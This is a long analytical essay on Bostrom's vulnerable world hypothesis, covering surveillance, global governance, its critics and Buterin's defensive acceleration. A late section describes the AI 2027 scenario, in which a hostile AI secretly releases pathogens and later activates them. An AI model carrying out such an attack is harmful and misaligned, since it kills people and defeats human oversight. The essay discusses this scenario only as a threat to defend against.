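| 1 | A few people whom nobody can deter | Yes, measured by the smallest capable group | Preventive policing, plus global governance where states refuse to police |
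| 2a | States and other powerful actors with incentives to attack or take risks | Sometimes, as a first-strike advantage or profitable conquest | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people who each do slight harm | No | Global governance; intensive policing only where harmful acts are hard to observe or spread through crime |
| 0 | Well-meaning people who misjudge a risk | No | Neither one directly; caution may help |

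Offense dominance in any ordinary sense requires an attacker, and Types 2b and 0 have none. Even if defenders could stop every attack, a civilization could still overheat its planet or destroy itself by accident. Bostrom's case is therefore broader than the claim that only central control is safe if offense dominates, and defensive technology could address only some of the vulnerabilities he describes.

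The two remedies also address different dangers. A state that watched its citizens perfectly would still have reason to strike first at a rival. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people, so better domestic control might make Type-2a dangers worse. For climate damage, a global authority could compel every state to regulate, and each state could punish polluters afterwards, since the few who escape would do little harm. He thinks only Type 1 may require stopping practically every destructive act in advance.

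### Why other remedies fall short

Giving up technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity in the world. Bostrom thinks this is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up selected lines of research is more sensible, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has foreseen. Secrecy doesn't prevent independent rediscovery, and controlling materials is hopeless when the ingredients are as common as glass. Deterrence fails against people who are willing to be destroyed themselves.

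Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reason is that nobody knows how many destroyers a future technology would require. Suppose the residual numbers 8,000, and the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 8,000 on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 100 to 1,000. Halving the residual removes the danger only if the technology requires more than 4,000 people. The share of cases in which it does is

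log 2 / log 8,000 ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. In the other 92 per cent, the remaining 4,000 are still enough.

Better motives would do more good among states. Two nuclear powers that trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear from a first-strike advantage. But preventing a Type 2b disaster would require a very large part of humanity to have better motives. Bostrom suspects a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might persuade half the world's people to do something slightly harmful. If greater altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only in the narrow range of cases where the gain fell between the two figures.

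Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. It works best when a vulnerability is temporary, because developing a defense earlier or a weapon later shortens the period of exposure. If destruction is still easier than defense at technological maturity, that period never ends. A 1 per cent chance of devastation each year would then amount to 63 per cent over a century and 99 per cent over about 460 years. This is Bostrom's best argument for permanent rather than temporary controls. It is also the hardest to test, because it depends on what will be possible once almost all technological progress is over.

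### How many plotters the police could miss

Suppose that each of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's one-in-a-million residual makes one attempt, and that the police miss a share *m* of the attempts. The expected number of successes is 8,000 × *m*. To keep it below 0.01, which means roughly a 1 per cent chance that anyone succeeds, requires

*m* < 0.01 / 8,000 = 1 / 800,000

The police can therefore miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. If a new group of 8,000 makes its attempts every year, even this standard allows an average of one success per century.

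Such a strict standard makes sense if one successful attack is enough to reach Bostrom's threshold, as with the pathogen that kills billions. But if each attack is a bomb that kills a million people, it would take 1,200 successes to kill 15 per cent of humanity. The police could miss nearly 15 per cent of the 8,000 attempts before deaths alone reached the threshold, although the loss of hundreds of cities would probably wreck the world economy well before then. The required reliability therefore varies enormously with the harm each attack does, and an imperfect system that would be useless against the pathogen could save most of the world's cities from the bomb.

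The police must also avoid accusing too many innocent people. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag 8 million of them to find 8,000 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. That ratio would put 800,000 innocent people in prison, and even meeting it would require the system to wrongly flag no more than one in 10,000. He also mentions milder options, such as barring suspects from the equipment they would need.

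### The High-tech Panopticon

To illustrate what sufficiently intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that cover all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. When the AI detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station reviews the recording and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the many ways someone could use such a system.

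Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. His estimate is about right. In 2019, monitoring the world's roughly 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (nearly $88 trillion), slightly above his limit, and 0.8 per cent of GDP adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries (about $135 trillion). By 2024, with 8.1 billion people and a world GDP of roughly $110 trillion at market rates, the market-rate share had fallen to almost exactly 1 per cent.

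It is less clear whether anyone could provide the service at that price. A budget of $140 a year comes to 1.6 cents an hour for the device, connection, storage, computing and staff. Staff costs depend heavily on the number of false alarms. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, and an officer works 1,800 hours a year and costs $20,000 a year, one false alarm per person per year would require about 740,000 officers and $15 billion, which is well within the budget. One per person per day would require 270 million officers and $5.4 trillion, nearly five times the whole budget. The burden would also be uneven, since $140 is a fifth of a year's income for someone who earns $700. Bostrom suggests that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes, if it worked as advertised.

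### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom offers the hypothesis as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance. He does not weigh it against dangers such as misuse by an intolerant majority, and he does not recommend building the Panopticon. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, not the power to police opinions or petty crime.

Readers have often taken Bostrom to be recommending more. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, presents a talk he gave in Vancouver as an argument for mass surveillance. The critic Tabarrok finds the original paper unclear on this point, because a box of policy implications near its beginning says that a general defense against black balls would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance worldwide. The box describes what complete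 protection would require without recommending it, but it is addressed to policymakers, some of whom may not read the rest of the paper.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the reasoning as well as the presentation. They describe the hypothesis as the most dramatic indication yet of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. In their terms, a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. Governments have traditionally used threats to justify emergency powers. If risks can justify them too, the emergency may spread to every part of life. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, similarly warn of "response risk", the danger that researchers studying catastrophes will recommend remedies that do humanity more harm than good.

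In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more oppressive only in proportion to the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's paper. But nobody can measure the threat from a technology that has not been invented, so it is difficult to keep measures in proportion to it. Hobson and Corry's worry is therefore reasonable even if Bostrom does not advocate what they fear. This dispute does not affect whether the hypothesis is true, which depends on who would cause such destruction and whether they could.

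### Who would do it, and who could

The figure of one in a million is a guess, and Bostrom offers no survey or crime statistics to support it. He argues that people vary so much that some fraction will do almost anything, however self-defeating, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He compares the people who might misuse easy nukes to hackers who have disabled a city's services for ransom, though he expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

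The comparison also points to a weakness in his figure. Extortionists want something, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are probably fewer, and may find it harder to recruit helpers. They also need the skill to use a weapon. If only one person in a thousand had that skill, and willingness were unrelated to skill, the 8,000 would shrink to 8. Where a single success is enough, the police could then miss one attempt in 800 instead of one in 800,000. That standard is much looser but still demanding, and the difference disappears if the technology becomes so simple that anyone can use it.

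History gives some support to those who doubt that capability will spread so far. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. The basic physics is public, but scarce materials have remained an obstacle. However, nuclear weapons are only one technology, and Bostrom chose the thought experiment precisely because they are hard to make in reality. In biology, he argues, the main security concern is increasingly information and techniques rather than samples of microbes. A new biological technique might at first require a specialized laboratory, and screening the staff could reduce the risk for a few years. The crucial question is whether the technique would later become easy enough for an amateur, which cannot be determined from past experience with nuclear weapons.

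*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, argues that states are the more proven danger. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of their own people. Neither reached Bostrom's threshold, but no lone killer has come close to it. Bostrom could reply that until now only states have had the means to kill on that scale. This is true, but his remedy is still open to the objection that it would give the most power to the kind of organization with the worst record.

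### Antidotes, maps and friendly worlds

Tabarrok also rejects the idea that inventions are like independent draws from an urn, because one invention can make another less dangerous. Good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could turn a black ball gray. If every black ball has such an antidote, he argues, faster and broader research makes people safer. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. That falls to 44 per cent if they draw two at once and 28 per cent if they draw five, because the black ball and its antidote are more likely to come out together.

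The calculation is sound, but it assumes that an antidote exists and works as soon as someone invents it. A vaccine protects nobody until factories make it and clinics administer it, and faster research does not necessarily speed up either step. Tabarrok assumes that technological maturity is safe and infers from this that antidotes exist. Bostrom doubts that assumption when he considers that destruction might keep its advantage permanently.

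Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies before we draw them from the urn. Like the "tech trees" in strategy games, the map would show which technologies are dangerous and which discoveries lead to them. He thinks technology must be easier to map than abstract science or art because engineers build on established techniques step by step. Bostrom similarly refines the urn metaphor by suggesting that balls might have textures that hint at their color and strings that tie them to other balls. But the forecasting methods Ćirković cites have mostly dealt with particular industries, such as aerospace and mining. A good map would also help would-be destroyers find dangerous technologies. Bostrom likewise notes that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information.

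Nielsen proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and doubts that anyone can test them in the usual way. A long run of harmless inventions would not refute the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it covers every technology that people might develop, and a catastrophe would not prove that disaster had been near-inevitable. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings. For example, a virus may cause a pandemic in one population but not in another with widespread immunity. Nielsen still takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously because fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons were all hard to foresee. This seems a good reason not to dismiss it, though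 it gives little basis for a precise probability.

### Could surveillance create more destroyers?

Bostrom treats the apocalyptic residual as more or less given, but repression might enlarge it. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism has radicalized a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilization. He fears a vicious circle in which surveillance creates enemies whose existence justifies more surveillance.

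Ćirković's evidence is a novel and the theoretical literature on totalitarianism, so how much repression enlarges the residual is unknown. The effect matters most if surveillance is only moderately effective. Suppose repression doubles the residual from 8,000 to 16,000. If the police previously missed half of all attempts and now miss 40 per cent, the expected successes rise from 4,000 to 6,400. A half-effective system might therefore leave people less safe as well as less free. If the police now miss only one in 1,000, the expected successes fall to 16, so an oppressive system that worked extremely well could reduce the danger despite creating more enemies, at least until it broke down. Ćirković concedes that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon could be necessary.

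Better design might reduce the resentment. Nielsen asks whether people could build "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He finds it encouraging that companies such as Apple seem to have done relatively little harm, even though they know far more about their users than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple cannot imprison anyone, and its customers can leave. Bostrom suggests a system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and reveals only the information each decision requires. Neither offers a finished design, and requiring several permissions would restrain a ruler only while the parties who grant them remain independent.

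## Singletons and weaker forms of central control

Bostrom's two remedies, preventive policing and global governance, are abilities rather than institutions. A world government might have both, but weaker arrangements might have only one, or enough of each to meet a given threat. How much power would have to be concentrated therefore depends on the threat.

### Five arrangements

The broadest category is the singleton, which need not be a government. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine could be one, and might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. A moral code could also spread until it became a singleton if its followers favored one another and could tell who was breaking it, since everyone else would then have a selfish reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent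 space colonies within reach.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races. The further claim that they could stop any catastrophic attack is partly true by definition, because a singleton can prevent every threat to its own existence. If one person with a pathogen could bring down a world government, that government would not be a singleton. We can't tell from this definition which real institutions would meet it.

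A world state is more specific than a singleton. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, Craig uses the political scientist Alexander Wendt's definition, under which a world state has a monopoly of force that its subjects accept as legitimate, makes law for all of them, and can act as a single agent. Craig regards the monopoly over war-making weapons as indispensable for preventing nuclear war. With only one arsenal in the world, no government could gain by striking first at another's. But taking missiles away from governments would not stop an individual from growing a virus at home, so a world state would also need effective police.

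A hegemon is a state much stronger than the others, which still govern themselves. Bostrom remarks that, for his hypothesis, one superpower would in theory be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on the rest of the world in a sufficiently dire emergency. That condition is hard to meet because a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can turn away foreign inspectors. A superpower strong enough to override such a country would nearly be a singleton. A weaker hegemon could discipline small states but not its main rivals, and nobody could discipline it.

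Each state could instead watch its own citizens, perhaps with something like the High-tech Panopticon. This might stop lone attackers without any world authority, but only if every state did it well. If each of 195 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its system reliable, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99^195, or about 14 per cent. Surveillance at home also wouldn't make governments less afraid of one another.

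Finally, states could give a treaty body limited powers, such as the right to inspect laboratories or confiscate certain materials. Bostrom describes two versions for a world in which a nuclear first strike is safe. In the first, the body orders every state to dismantle its weapons and then inspects as intrusively as necessary. In the second, it also keeps its own arsenal in case some state tries to rebuild. The second version would come close to a world state in Craig's sense.

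| Arrangement | Could it stop lone attackers? | Could it stop first strikes and arms races between states? |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Yes, if they threaten its existence (by definition) | Yes, if it uses its power to do so |
| World state | Only with effective police as well as a monopoly on weapons of war | Yes, while it keeps the monopoly |
| Hegemon | Only where it can make other states police their citizens | Among weaker states, but not between itself and a rival that can retaliate |
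| Surveillance by separate states | Yes, if every state takes part and succeeds | No |
| Treaty body with enforcement powers | Only if the treaty covers the means of attack and inspectors can find them | Yes, if members cannot evade or block it |

### Weapons that pierce every border

The worry that new weapons could leave states unable to protect anyone predates nuclear physics. In the eighteenth century, Samuel Johnson wrote that if wicked people could invade from the sky, "neither walls, nor mountains, nor seas, could afford security". Benjamin Franklin, who saw a balloon ascent in Paris in 1783, doubted that any prince could afford enough troops to guard a whole country against ten thousand men descending from the clouds. The political scientist John Herz's *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), which cites both remarks in its notes, developed this worry into a theory of the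 state.

Stirk (2005), in *John H. Herz*, explains Herz's view that modern states could claim exclusive authority over their territory because they could keep others out of it. Herz called this having a "hard shell". He found the idea in Leibniz, who defined a sovereign as a ruler who could constrain his subjects by force but could not be constrained in this way by a superior. The League of Nations still turned down applicants, such as Liechtenstein, that could not defend themselves. Economic blockade, propaganda and air warfare had begun to weaken the shell before nuclear weapons bypassed it. Herz concluded that the nation-state's role as the basic unit of protection had become doubtful.

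Eleven years later, Herz took back part of this in *The Territorial State Revisited* (1968). According to Stirk, Herz called the earlier essay somewhat rash and pointed to signs of a "new territoriality". For example, intercontinental missiles had made the superpowers less dependent on bases in other countries. He feared it was almost too late for territorial states to recover, but he foresaw "genuine, raw chaos" as the alternative rather than a supranational authority.

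The revision matters for the case for central control because even if states can no longer protect their people, a world authority won't necessarily replace them or do better. States have proved durable, with United Nations membership growing from 82 in 1957 to 193 today. Their durability doesn't prove that they protect anyone, since luck may have played a part. But Herz's original argument also moves too quickly from the claim that weapons can cross a state's borders to the claim that the state cannot survive. For example, nuclear missiles can destroy a country even if nobody could conquer it.

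### Mutual restraint without a ruler

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, and that technology has made this necessary on a global scale. He calls his alternative "negarchy". According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, hierarchy creates order through subordination, whereas negarchy creates it mainly through mutual restraints. Deudney's historical example is the American union from 1787 to 1861, in which the central government had no monopoly of legitimate violence and the member states were not fully independent. The precedent is mixed because this arrangement ended in civil war.

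In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) explains why he doesn't expect a world state, even though he argues that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy among countries behind. States have usually formed when one group became strong enough to subdue its neighbors, or when several groups united against an outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it easier for countries to destroy one another but harder to conquer one another, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy unless people settle other planets.

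To avoid this, he proposes a world government that is not a state. Countries would accept increasingly binding restraints on one another, and would have fewer nuclear weapons and take longer to use them. A global agency might, for example, hold part of the launch codes and release them only under agreed conditions. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, also thinks a ban on ballistic missiles deserves more attention. Missiles can reach anywhere on Earth in less than an hour, and past nuclear treaties have mostly limited delivery systems rather than warheads. Without missiles, a government that received a false warning would have more time to discover the mistake.

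Such restraints suit weapons that only states can build. They do less against a person with a dangerous virus, who has no arsenal to reduce and has signed no treaty. Deudney acknowledges that if nuclear weapons leak to cults or criminal gangs, governments will have to cooperate in policing and intelligence, and that counter-terrorism erodes individual rights. So if individuals could easily cause mass destruction, much of the hierarchy he wants to avoid would return, at least within each country.

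Craig doubts that restraint would work even between states. He argues that Deudney's order would amount to a Pax Americana, a peace on American terms, which illiberal nuclear powers would reject. His main evidence is the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control. American officials proposed gradually handing the country's atomic materials, facilities and know-how to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, mostly from the West, while the United States still had its bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch then made the plan stricter by requiring that inspection be fully in place before the United States handed over anything, and that no country could veto Security Council action against a violator. The Americans knew that Stalin was already running a secret bomb project.

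Neither government would take the risk. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough. Craig infers that only a world state could reassure everyone, but he adds that countries will not accept one that a single power effectively dominates. The evidence supports his pessimism more than his case for a world state. If Stalin would not admit inspectors, he would hardly have handed over his army. Weaker agreements have had some success. Deudney notes that later treaties banned some nuclear tests, kept nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and off the seabed, and substantially reduced both superpowers' arsenals, though much of this progress has unraveled since about 2000.

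Kokotajlo (2025), a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, agrees with Buterin in his comments, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, that building a single AI hegemon is not the only path. But he doesn't think it is always possible to protect people by strengthening their defenses. He points out that societies hunt down murderers because they cannot give everyone body armor. For advanced AI, he wants international coordination. He regards this as "one hegemon" only in roughly the sense that the UN Security Council is one, and so "not in the really dangerous sense". He thinks this could work even if offense generally beats defense, as he believes it does for AI. If he is right, offense dominance calls for joint control of some activities but not for a ruler.

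One reader, Noah Weinberger, replied that the Security Council is a discouraging model. Each of its five permanent members can veto any resolution, including the United States and China, the two leading competitors in AI. This objection is serious because the veto is much of what makes the Council safe. The great powers can belong to it because it can never act against them, but their own AI projects most need control. Baruch tried to remove the veto for nuclear weapons, which helped make his plan unacceptable to Stalin. A new treaty could use different voting rules, but its members would still have to decide whether the body it creates can overrule them.

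### How safe the center would be

Even a central authority that nobody captures can make mistakes, and its mistakes would affect everyone. If one country bans a promising vaccine technique, others can keep developing it and show that the ban was unnecessary. A global ban would leave no country free to do this. Bostrom also thinks a body so remote from the people it governs might become rigid or drift from the public interest.

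The capture of a world government by a pernicious ideology or special interest would be worse because it might last. The new rulers might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanently stable. He suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself as a precaution, but a bad one would have no reason to do so.

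The arithmetic that makes a permanent vulnerability so dangerous therefore also applies to central control. If the chance of irreversible capture is one in a thousand each year, it is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If central control has to be permanent, being safer than a world of many states is not enough in the long run, and it must keep getting safer.

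The weapons used to justify central control could also help someone seize it. If technology allows a dozen people to destroy a city, it may allow a dozen officials to overpower a government, and officials have access that outsiders lack. A world state with a monopoly on force would make a takeover easier, because everyone else would be disarmed, and no outside army could reverse it. In AD 193, by contrast, the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. The buyer lasted about nine weeks, because provincial commanders still had armies and one of them marched on Rome.

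Dividing control is the obvious precaution. Suppose that five independent bodies each hold a key to the center's weapons, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands in a given decade. If using the weapons requires all five keys, the chance that conspirators obtain them is

0.05^5 ≈ 1 in 3.2 million

But a single bad keyholder could then paralyze the center in an emergency, and the chance that there is at least one is

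1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23 per cent

If any three of the five keys are enough, conspirators need three either to seize the weapons or to block their use, and their chance of getting three is only about 0.12 per cent. Majority control therefore looks much better than giving each body a veto. But this estimate assumes that the bodies fail independently. If one ideology could win over all five at once, the extra keys would give little protection.

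### Tabarrok's case against a world surveillance state

Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would increase existential risk, even leaving aside the loss of freedom. Such a state must stay in power to keep preventing disasters. It would therefore have reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might create rivals, like the merchants and industrialists who once challenged Europe's landowners. It would also want to stay ahead of its subjects in technology, which would give it a motive to develop the weapons it denies to others.

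He adds that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Governments could already end fossil-fuel and farm subsidies that are known to do harm, but powerful groups benefit from them. A world state would spread the cost of such favors over billions more taxpayers, so each would have even less reason to object.

This last argument is persuasive because it assumes only ordinary politics. The claim about weapons is weaker, because governments have mostly built their deadliest weapons out of fear of other governments, and a world state would have no other governments to fear. Tabarrok replies in effect that civil wars can be as deadly as foreign ones. That is true, but a government that faces only lightly armed rebels has less need for new weapons of mass destruction than one in an arms race.

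Several readers objected that the essay overstates Bostrom's position by treating measures he analyzes as measures he advocates. One also pointed out that a black ball of the relevant type devastates civilization by default, so a technology that good vaccines or masks would save us from doesn't count as one. Another suggested that stronger surveillance could be temporary and cover only particular activities. Tabarrok admitted to some loose wording, but answered that temporary powers are safe only if people have a reliable way to take them back.

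The readers are right about Bostrom, but most of Tabarrok's case against a world surveillance state does not depend on whether Bostrom recommends one. Tabarrok has found a real gap, because showing that a strong enough authority could stop an attack does not show that it would, or that it would behave well afterward.

### Getting there

Even if a singleton would be safe once established, building it might be too dangerous. Bostrom warns that trying to create one by force, in a world where opponents have significant power, could do great harm and carry great risks. The danger is greatest if the result would be permanent, because rivals would see their last chance to resist disappearing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks war now would carry a 30 per cent chance of national ruin, while continued coexistence with its rival would carry only 10 per cent, so it prefers to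 wait. If the rival then comes close to gaining permanent control, and the government puts the chance that this would be ruinous at 40 per cent, war becomes the less risky option, even if the rival sought control to end the danger of war. Craig sees a similar dilemma in any radical change to an order that nuclear deterrence helps to keep stable.

A sudden technological lead might prevent such a war. Bostrom thinks that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could let one agency prevent all others from catching up. If the breakthrough came quickly enough, rivals would have no time to attack. But whoever won the race would rule, and winning it is poor evidence of being fit to govern the world. Rivals who suspected such a project might also attack before it was ready.

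Establishing central control by consent would be safer but slower. Bostrom observes that the superpowers managed only limited disarmament during decades of nuclear danger that all sides acknowledged. He adds that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign an agreement, another may have changed its mind. A catastrophe could speed up agreement, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Deudney once hoped that the use of a nuclear weapon would have that effect, but he has become less confident and fears that it might instead begin a long period of further arms racing and nuclear use.

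## Defensive acceleration

Buterin wants to change the balance between attack and defense, whereas proposals for a world authority mostly take it as given and focus on who should manage the danger. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) argues that the pursuit of profit won't automatically produce the technologies people need, so they have to choose which ones to speed up. He developed this into a general program in *d/acc* (January 2025) and applied it to a very hard case, a hostile superintelligent AI, in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025).

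### Mountains and steppe

Switzerland is Buterin's main example of a country whose terrain helps keep it free. Its cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and many residents don't know who the president is. He credits the survival of this loosely governed country partly to skillful politics and partly to the Alps, which make invasion difficult. Mountains also helped the peoples of Zomia stay independent. The Eurasian steppe is his example of the opposite, probably because horsemen could cross the open grassland almost at will, so a community there had few choices except to conquer its neighbors or accept a strong ruler's protection.

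Buterin thinks the ideal is easy trade and difficult invasion, as on an island with good harbors. A technology that made attacks harder without cutting people off from one another would give a flat country the kind of protection the Alps gave Switzerland.

Terrain explains only part of the pattern, however. French armies conquered Switzerland in 1798 and replaced the old confederation with a centralized republic. Denmark, whose highest hill is about 170 meters, fell to Germany in a single morning in 1940, yet it is now one of the freest countries in the world and relies on allies for its defense. James C. Scott, the political scientist whose book made Zomia famous, thought his account stopped applying around 1950, when technology shifted the advantage to states by letting them reach the hills with roads, aircraft and telephones.

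### The danger from the center

In *d/acc*, Buterin defends combining acceleration, defense and decentralization by asking what happens when people give up one of the three. Some enthusiasts want to give everyone powerful tools and don't much care whether the tools favor attack. They may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear. But if attack becomes easy, a self-appointed protector may still take over, so decentralization without defense tends to undermine itself.

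At the extreme, giving up decentralization leads to something like Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Buterin sees central control as a spectrum and also objects to milder forms, such as biotechnology companies that resist public scrutiny of their vaccines.

The 2023 essay gives a better reason to see the center as a source of danger than the failures of health agencies during the Covid pandemic. Buterin cites a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even under a despot, some people used to be free in practice, because the ruler could not be everywhere or attend to everything. Modern transport made distance matter less, and AI may make the limits of a ruler's attention matter less too. OpenAI was then serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar management tools would let 500 people, or a board of five, control a country. The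 comparison is loose, since willing customers are easier to manage than rebellious subjects. His argument about armies is stronger. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or to start a war, and a ruler with an army of robots would no longer need their consent.

He also doubts that people would trust anyone with such power. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather see highly advanced AI delayed by a decade for everyone or monopolized by one group with a decade's head start. The possible monopolists included a company, a government and an international body. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin's followers are not typical of the public, so the polls are weak evidence of what most people want, but they suggest that a central AI project would struggle for support even among people who take the dangers seriously.

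The remaining option is to keep defense and decentralization but give up acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin argues that this would delay medicine and economic growth, and that whoever cheated and kept advancing would get ahead. He makes an exception for the most dangerous AI, which he would slow by regulating the hardware.

### Biological defenses

Buterin pointed out in 2023 that a customer could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the product within five days. Someone could also release a virus without anyone learning who had made it. His model for a defense is the water engineering that defeated cholera in the nineteenth century. Clean water protected people even if they knew nothing about germs, and he hopes that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps can make air safer in the same way. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall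 in 2021, pays for open-source work on such technologies. Buterin imagines that within a month of an outbreak, people around the world could have a locally made vaccine that they can give themselves as a nasal spray.

In *My response to AI 2027*, he estimates how much these measures could achieve together. Better air might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that tell people at once that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune defenses of the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction is

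4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An outbreak dies out when that number falls below one. Buterin puts the overall reduction at "perhaps 10-20x". An 18-fold cut would leave 0.67 to 1 new cases per case, enough to stop an outbreak from growing, but a tenfold cut would leave 1.2 to 1.8. His conclusion that even measles could no longer spread therefore requires a reduction near the top of his range.

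The multiplication also assumes that everyone has all three protections. If each measure instead misses a tenth of transmission, the combined reduction is about 11-fold when the gaps are unrelated, but only 6.7-fold when all three miss the same tenth, perhaps because some towns install nothing.

A further assumption, which may not hold, is that the measures work independently, so that tests are just as useful where the air is already clean. Suppose that three quarters of infections happen in public buildings and a quarter at home. Perfectly clean air in public buildings would cut total infections fourfold. Tests that led most infected people to stay home could prevent eight ninths of the infections in public buildings, which alone would cut total infections threefold. But the two together would still leave all the infections at home, so they would cut the total fourfold, not twelvefold.

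| Assumption | Combined cut | New measles cases per case |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption, independent measures | 18-fold | 0.67 to 1 |
| Each measure misses a tenth, gaps unrelated | 11-fold | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| All measures miss the same tenth | 6.7-fold | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Clean air and tests prevent the same infections | 6-fold | 2 to 3 |

Even the last row would be a large improvement. Each case of the original strain of Covid infected roughly three people, so a sixfold cut would have stopped it. A disease as contagious as measles would still spread, but much more slowly. The fifth round of infections from a single case would include 243 people if each case led to three others, compared with 1.9 million if each led to 18. A vaccine that takes a month or two would then arrive in time to help most people.

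Some measures also depend less on full adoption than others. A filter protects people who do nothing, whereas a test helps only if people act on the result. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes a scenario set in 2042 in which 60 per cent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester beeps and stay home if infected. That is enough to end a pandemic because filtered air has already prevented much of the transmission. The scenario is an illustration rather than a model, but it shows why he emphasizes defenses that require no cooperation.

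*AI 2027* describes a threat that is harder to defend against, in which an AI releases a dozen pathogens that spread without causing noticeable illness, then activates them with a chemical spray. Standard PCR tests look for known genetic sequences and would miss a new one. Buterin therefore relies on machines that continually sequence whatever is in the environment and raise an alarm when something unfamiliar appears. He concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules).

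### Software, infrastructure and information

Buterin expects defenders to find nearly all the dangerous flaws in their software, which resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero days. But in *My response to AI 2027*, he predicts that some flaws will persist where people have trouble specifying what they want a program to do, and in less important components, where companies would rather add features than pay for security. A safe design isolates both kinds of flaws from the small core of code on which lives depend. Web browsers already do something similar when they prevent a page from reading other files on a computer.

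Buterin's evidence that strong security is possible comes partly from cryptocurrency. Anyone who can hack into people's wallets can steal from them anonymously, and hundreds of billions of dollars are at stake. Buterin admits that thieves have taken far more than he would like, but most of the money has remained secure for over a decade. This is better evidence than a lack of breaches in an obscure system would be, because so many people have had a reason to attack.

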